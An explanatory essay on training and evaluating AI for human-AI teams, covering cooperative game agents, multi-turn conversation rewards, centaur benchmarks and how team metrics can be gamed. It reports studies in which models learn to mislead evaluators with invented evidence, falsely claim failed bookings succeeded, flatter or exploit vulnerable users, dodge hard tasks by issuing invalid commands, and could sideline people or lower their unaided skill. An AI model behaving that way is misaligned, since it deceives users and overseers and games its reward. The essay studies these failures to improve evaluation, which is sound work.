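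For comparison, the researchers trained a model to imitate recorded human players, then trained another agent to score well alongside it. They tested the agents with 60 people, each paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model scored highest in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best self-trained agent in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-trained agents' habits, which the simulated human couldn't do.

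Later research cast doubt on the inference that an AI needs human data to work well with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at the start, middle and end of its training. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96 versions. In a study with 114 people, it scored higher than an agent trained with a model that imitated human play, and people preferred it.

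When the agent trained without the less skilled partners, it and a simulated human delivered 4.7 soups per game instead of 10.6. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether their own agent benefited from variety rather than realism, but thought it unlikely. The newer result makes that explanation more plausible, though it doesn't show that human data are useless, since the imitation was based on only a few recorded games per kitchen.

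These agents still trained in the kitchens where researchers tested them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens, and had the agent predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner. In games with 73 people, the agent scored higher than five other types of agent, and people rated it the most adaptive. It did this without having trained in the two test kitchens, where four of the other five types had trained.

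The best evidence still comes from tests with people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that imitations of human players didn't cover the full range of human play, so testing with them can't fully compare training methods. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested agents with 40 people, pairs of one agent and one person generally scored lower than pairs of agents. A newer approach skips this kind of training. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents such as GPT-6 Astra write programs that play cooperative games, including *Overcooked* and Hanabi.

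### Rewarding the whole conversation

Developers usually train chatbots to give the reply that looks best at that moment. This favours a complete answer over a question, even if the question would lead to a better result. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, instead reward a reply for what happens later in the conversation:

1. The assistant produces a possible reply to the conversation so far.
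2. A user simulator, which has a goal the assistant can't see, continues the conversation for a few turns.
3. A program or another language model scores how well the outcome meets the goal. A language model also scores how engaging the conversation was, and the system subtracts a penalty for length.
4. The average score over the simulated continuations becomes the reward for the original reply.
5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

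In one example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one immediately, guessing that the user also wanted punctuation and common words removed. CollabLLM first asked what the user wanted. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the complete answer higher, but the question received a higher multi-turn reward because the conversation that followed it ended with working code.

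Wu and colleagues report 18.5% higher task performance than the best baseline, which was the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, instructed to ask questions. The figure is an average of three relative gains.

| | Model told to ask questions | CollabLLM | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a target article (0 to 100) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 5% |
| Coding problems solved | 11.0% | 13.0% | 18% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 12.5% | 16.5% | 32% |

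The gains look smaller in their original units. A gain of 4 percentage points on 200 mathematics problems is eight more correct answers, which could be due to chance. All of these results come from simulated users. Scores for interactivity rose by 46.3%, but that is less surprising because interactivity was part of the reward.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original model and took 10.4% less time. They rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average. The time saving is an external result, but participants judged their own documents, so the study doesn't establish that the writing was better.

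The training also made CollabLLM ask some unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model, but it answered only 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. Some people in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

Suh and colleagues (2026) built directly on this work by training an assistant with a simulator fitted to real messages, and people preferred the resulting assistant. But rewarding people's preferences can teach an AI to be persuasive.

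A stricter reward would depend on what happens after the conversation, such as whether the code needed repairs. For teaching, the reward could depend on how well people solve new problems without the AI, which Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure before and after a session. These results are slow and expensive to collect, so for now they are better suited to choosing between a few finished versions of an AI than to training one.

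### Benchmarks as incentives

Developers tend to keep the changes that raise their scores on public benchmarks, so these benchmarks also act as a slow form of selection. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, like Kulveit and colleagues, worry that benchmarks that test AI alone encourage developers to replace people. The concern goes back to Brynjolfsson's (2022) essay on the "Turing Trap", in which machines that imitate people concentrate wealth and power, and those without power have no way to improve their position.

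Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose a remedy called the *centaur evaluation*, in which a person and an AI solve a task together under explicit rules for what each can see and how the result is scored. They write the team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the AI's budget of tokens (the small pieces of text it processes) and L is the minutes of human time. The person's performance alone is f(0, L), the AI's alone is f(K, 0), and the slope in L is how much another minute of human time adds.

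Suppose an AI scores 68 alone, 70 with ten minutes of human time and 85 with twenty. A benchmark that allowed only ten minutes would make the person look almost useless. Reporting several time limits would show that the second ten minutes added 15 points.

Some evidence supports the premise that ordinary benchmarks favour the wrong models for this purpose. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had AI models do seven realistic work tasks and also write advice for a weaker model doing the same tasks. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best adviser. On three, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the models. The advice went to a model, though, and people may ignore bad advice or need a different kind of help.

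The choice of tasks can also make teams look better than they are. In the coding benchmark *CentaurEval* (2025), software developers solved 20% of the tasks alone and 30% with an AI, while the AI alone solved none. But the designers built the tasks to keep the AI's solo score near zero. The result shows that teams can do well on problems an AI can't solve alone, but it gives little evidence of how common such problems are at work. A stronger model could also soon make the benchmark obsolete.

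A deeper objection is that buyers may want automation. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, businesses use whatever combination of people and machines they believe is cheapest. If an AI alone scores 90 and a team scores 92 but needs an hour of someone's time, many companies will choose the AI. Developers who want those customers will build AI that works alone, whatever the leaderboard rewards.

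Counting human time doesn't solve this problem for centaur evaluations. If the score subtracts the cost of each minute, a developer can often raise the score by removing the person. If everyone gets the same number of minutes, the benchmark rewards good use of human time, but a buyer can still look at f(K, 0) and decide to do without the person.

There is demand for AI that assists people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that 52% of tasks brought to Claude augmented a person's work instead of automating it, up from 47% in 2025. But the people using a chatbot don't always decide how many staff a company employs. Centaur evaluations seem most likely to influence developers in fields such as medicine, where buyers often have to keep a person in charge and need to know which AI that person will work with best. Where the AI alone is cheaper and good enough, a new benchmark probably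 won't change what companies buy, and anyone who wants to keep people involved would need to change the costs or the rules.

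## How a team metric can reward the wrong behaviour

A team's score depends on the person as well as the AI, including what the person believes about the work, which tasks they attempt and how much they could do alone. An AI trained on that score can therefore learn to raise it by changing the person, even without planning to. If a flattering reply and an informative one earn the same rating, training reinforces both equally.

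An AI can raise a team's score without improving the outcome in at least four ways. It can win undeserved approval for its work, leave the person with nothing to contribute, steer towards easy tasks or easily pleased users, or lower the person's unaided score, which is the baseline. Researchers and developers have seen trained models win undeserved approval and avoid hard tasks. It is still only a prediction that training on a team score would teach an AI to sideline people or weaken their skills, although using AI can lower people's unaided performance as a side effect.

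### Winning the judge's approval

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the chatbot's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as the easiest way to improve a rating is to improve the answer, but on hard questions it may be easier to make a wrong answer look right.

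*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of this with human evaluators. The models answered questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten for a program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of the models' work more often. The last row of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

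| | Questions, reward model made for the task | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong work that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests the evaluators tried.

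A later review, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in the training. The software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the passages. Under those conditions, a model could learn to be persuasive but had little chance of learning to be right. With the text restored, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When the passages were cut again, the newer model learned little, but unlike the older one, it did not gain reward while losing accuracy.

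The original researchers told the reviewers that limited information was part of the design, though they didn't mention this in their paper. The reviewers re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. The original figures are still evidence that a model can come to mislead people when neither it nor its judge has the facts, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

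Users who rate their own conversations are easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because the conversation gives the model information about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error earned poor ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them and encouraged their habits, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change.

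The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the data, the assistant stopped making the false claims about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all. The researchers had written these users to be exploitable, so the experiments show what an assistant can learn to do with such users but not how common they are.

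*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar case in a commercial product, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started.

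OpenAI believes several changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause. But approval misled the company twice, first as a training reward and then as the test for release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

### What users approve of in real conversations

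Long-term satisfaction is a better target only if people eventually notice the harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, looked for this kind of harm in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. In the study, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone truly values, so the study mostly used an AI classifier to rate the *potential* for disempowerment.

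Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), more often than severe potential of any other kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. In some of the worst cases, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that people were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

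The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the transcript showed that the user had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own. These low ratings are unsurprising, because the classifier identified many of these cases by the regret users expressed.

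These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People with personal troubles might rate replies more generously, although the pattern held across subject areas.

The study also doesn't show that training on ratings made Claude behave this way. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the kind of model that supplies the reward in training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. When they picked the reply the model scored highest from up to 32 candidates, the share of disempowering replies changed little. Training with that preference model would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have fixed it either.

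### Waiting for the outcome

One remedy is to ask people for their rating after they have seen the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a training method. In its main example, a shopping assistant has access to the features of three products, and a customer has to rely on its descriptions. Ordinary training uses a rating the customer gives straight after the conversation. In RLHS, the customer first learns whether the chosen product meets their requirement. The assistant can't change the product by describing it favourably, so raising false hopes doesn't improve its rating.

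A language model played the customer during training, but the researchers tested the finished assistants with 200 people and scored each choice from −1 to 1. An unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, and less if the customer paid more than necessary.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
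| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly identical immediate ratings, so a developer who saw only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. Yet people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

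Shopping suits this method unusually well, because a product either has the required feature or doesn't. Participants also read prepared replies and chose from a few fixed questions. For a medical or career decision, a developer would have to wait years for the outcome or simulate it. Liang and colleagues argue that an assistant can't exploit errors in the simulation through what it tells the user, but an inaccurate simulation would still reward wrong advice.

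A later rating from the user also doesn't help if the user never discovers the truth. Most of the users in Anthropic's study who had acted on false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. Someone outside the team would have to check those beliefs against other evidence, which is slow and raises privacy problems.

### Making the person superfluous

A shared reward scores the team as a whole and doesn't measure what each member contributed. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests two AI systems with the same person, one that consults that person and one that doesn't. To see what each member adds, the developer repeats the test with the person idle and then with the AI idle.

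| | AI that consults | AI that ignores its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score | 80 | 82 |
| Score with the person idle | 50 | 82 |
| Score with the AI idle | 60 | 60 |
| Loss if the person drops out | 30 | 0 |
| Loss if the AI drops out | 20 | 22 |

The shared reward favours the AI that ignores its partner. If the score covers everything the organisation wants, that AI is the right choice and the person's time is better spent elsewhere, but not if the person is there to do something the score leaves out.

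For instance, suppose that training contained only ordinary cases, but real use includes 5 emergencies for every 1,000 ordinary cases. Mishandling an emergency does as much harm as getting 10 ordinary cases wrong. A person who works closely with an AI that consults them might catch four of the five emergencies. If that team gets 800 ordinary cases right, its net result is 800 − 10 = 790. A person who has nothing to do because the AI doesn't consult them might stop paying attention and catch none. If that team gets 820 ordinary cases right, its net result is 820 − 50 = 770.

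There is some evidence that a team can score higher when its AI ignores the person. In the target-chasing game that Mayer and colleagues studied, the AI that ignored the person's intentions earned the best team score when there were few targets. But they included that behaviour for comparison, so the result doesn't show that training on a team score would produce it.

Swapping partners is another way to test for this. Suppose the AI that consults scores 80 with a skilled partner, 68 with a novice and 50 with someone who does nothing, while the AI that ignores people scores 82 with all of them. A score that never changes suggests that the AI isn't using its partner, but doesn't prove it, because an AI that is very good at making up for weak partners could also have a steady score. A more decisive test is to give the person a fact that the task requires and the AI lacks, such as a customer's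 budget. An AI that never asks for it will fail, however capable it is.

New partners can also expose the opposite problem, in which the person makes up for the AI's faults. Carroll and colleagues suspected that people in their cooking game had learned to work around the habits of self-trained agents. An experienced partner can hide an AI's faults this way until the AI is paired with someone who hasn't yet learned to work around them.

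A developer might put these tests into the reward, for example by rewarding the AI for what the person adds, T − A. But the AI could then raise its reward by doing badly whenever the person is idle. If T stays at 80 and A falls from 50 to 30, the reward rises from 30 to 50. Removal and partner swaps are safer as checks on a finished AI, with cases and partners not used in its training.

### Steering towards easy tasks and easy users

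An AI can also raise its success rate by getting users to drop tasks it would probably fail. Suppose an assistant receives 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. It completes 65 of the 100. If it gets users to drop half of the hard tasks, it completes 55 of the remaining 75. Its success rate rises from 65% to 73%, although it completes ten fewer tasks.

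Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an example of this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer has to issue commands in a set format to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so they never counted against the model, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks that it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

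Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made to code, with no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of replies with edits fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. In the CollabLLM experiments, by contrast, the developers wanted more questions because they led to better results. The number of questions therefore doesn't show whether an assistant is clarifying a task or avoiding it.

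Cursor doesn't report how often either behaviour occurred, and this is the company's own account. But it has little reason to invent faults in its training, and both faults follow naturally from the rewards it describes. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the feedback comes from people who are trying to get something done. That is probably true of broken commands, which leave the work undone, but the argument is weaker for flattery, since the users who tried the new GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it.

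Steering by a metric can also change who uses the product. Suppose 60 users rate an assistant 5 and 40 rate it 2, for an average of 3.8. If 20 of the dissatisfied users stop using it, the average rises to 4.25 even though the assistant has not improved for anyone.

Evaluators can counter this by fixing the list of tasks and users before the test and counting every abandoned task as a failure. In the example with 100 tasks, the assistant that got users to drop hard tasks would then score 55% instead of 73%. But some tasks should be abandoned, such as impossible or dangerous ones, so an outside judge should review a sample of the abandoned tasks and decide which the AI was right to drop. A live product has no fixed list because users choose what to ask for, and they may stop bringing the kinds of tasks that went badly. The developer can keep a separate fixed set for testing, but it will gradually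 become less like what users want.

Averages are also a poor way to find harm to a small group. If an AI treats 2% of users badly and everyone else well, its average score falls by at most 2 percentage points. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting flagged conversations from the training data, because a general test may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Evaluators who know which people are likely to be vulnerable can also include more of them in the test.

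### Weakening the comparison

If a developer defines success as augmentation, G = T − H, where T is the team's score and H is the person's score alone, G rises when the team improves and also when the person gets worse at working alone. If T is 80 and H is 60, G is 20. If H falls to 50 while T stays at 80, G rises to 30. The AI appears 50% more valuable, although the team's work is no better and the person is less able to manage without it. G can rise even if the team gets worse. If T falls from 80 to 75 and H falls from 60 to 50, G rises from 20 to 25.

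Training on T alone doesn't reward the AI for lowering H, but it doesn't protect H either. Subtracting a baseline recorded before training, such as 60, doesn't change what the AI learns, because anything that raises T − 60 also raises T. The AI is rewarded for lowering H if evaluators measure H again after people have used the AI and subtract the new figure from T in the reward.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short period of AI use lowers unaided performance. They randomly assigned people to solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, which had the correct solutions. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem, which the researchers took as a sign of giving up.

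| Last three problems, without AI | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, after using AI (185 people) | 57% | 20% |
| Experiment 1, never used AI (120 people) | 74% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, after using AI (308 people) | 71% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, never used AI (277 people) | 77% | 7% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers, so the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone without help at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant. Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern in a third experiment, on reading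 comprehension.

The control group also had more practice, since they had just solved similar problems themselves. Some of the gap may therefore reflect learning that the AI group missed rather than ability they lost. This makes little difference to G, because H is lower than it would have been in either case. The participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people with more at stake might have tried harder once the AI was gone.

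How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't show that the type of use caused the difference. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 lowered school students' later unaided performance. A version designed as a tutor partly reduced the harm. Liu and colleagues group Shen and Tamkin's 2026 study of skill formation with the earlier small-sample evidence.

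These experiments involve students or online participants. The best-known evidence about professionals is the Polish study mentioned earlier (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to Sánchez, it compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after four centres introduced it. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A change in the mix of patients, the time of year or a longer trend might explain some or all of the fall.

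A newer study found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference between the periods before and after AI was not significant for this group once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

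The Norwegian results do not rule out a decline. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were still gaining ordinary experience, which could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so the question remains open.

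Nothing in these studies suggests that anyone trained the AI systems to increase T − H. Lower unaided scores after using them would be a side effect, and wouldn't show that a model had learned to weaken people's skills. But if H can fall by accident, a reward that rises when H falls could make it fall further.

### Protecting the baseline

The evaluator should measure H before people start using the AI, keep that figure as the baseline, and retest people without AI at regular intervals. In the example where H falls from 60 to 50, the evaluator would then report a gain of 20 over the original baseline and a loss of 10 in unaided performance, instead of a gain of 30.

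A baseline fixed in advance can become outdated. If people would have improved from 60 to 65 through practice without the AI, the true gain and the true loss of skill are both 15. Detecting this requires a comparison group that continues without AI, and METR's experience suggests that few people will volunteer for one. New employees who have always worked with AI have no earlier baseline.

Usage records can't replace unaided tests. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that they show tasks and outputs but not whether users are becoming more capable of working alone. Fan proposes linking the records, with users' consent, to independent assessments and randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. The results would show which kinds of help preserve skill, if the people who consent aren't too different from those who refuse.

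Some lost skills may not matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. An organisation should concentrate on the skills people need to work when the AI is unavailable or to notice when it is wrong. For those skills, setting a minimum unaided score is better than subtracting H in the reward, because the AI can't increase its reward by lowering H.

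Doctors must work without AI during regular tests, so their patients may lose the benefit of its help. The tests also need to be large. Reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period, so a group of hospitals could monitor its doctors as a whole but would rarely have enough data to tell whether one doctor had lost skill.
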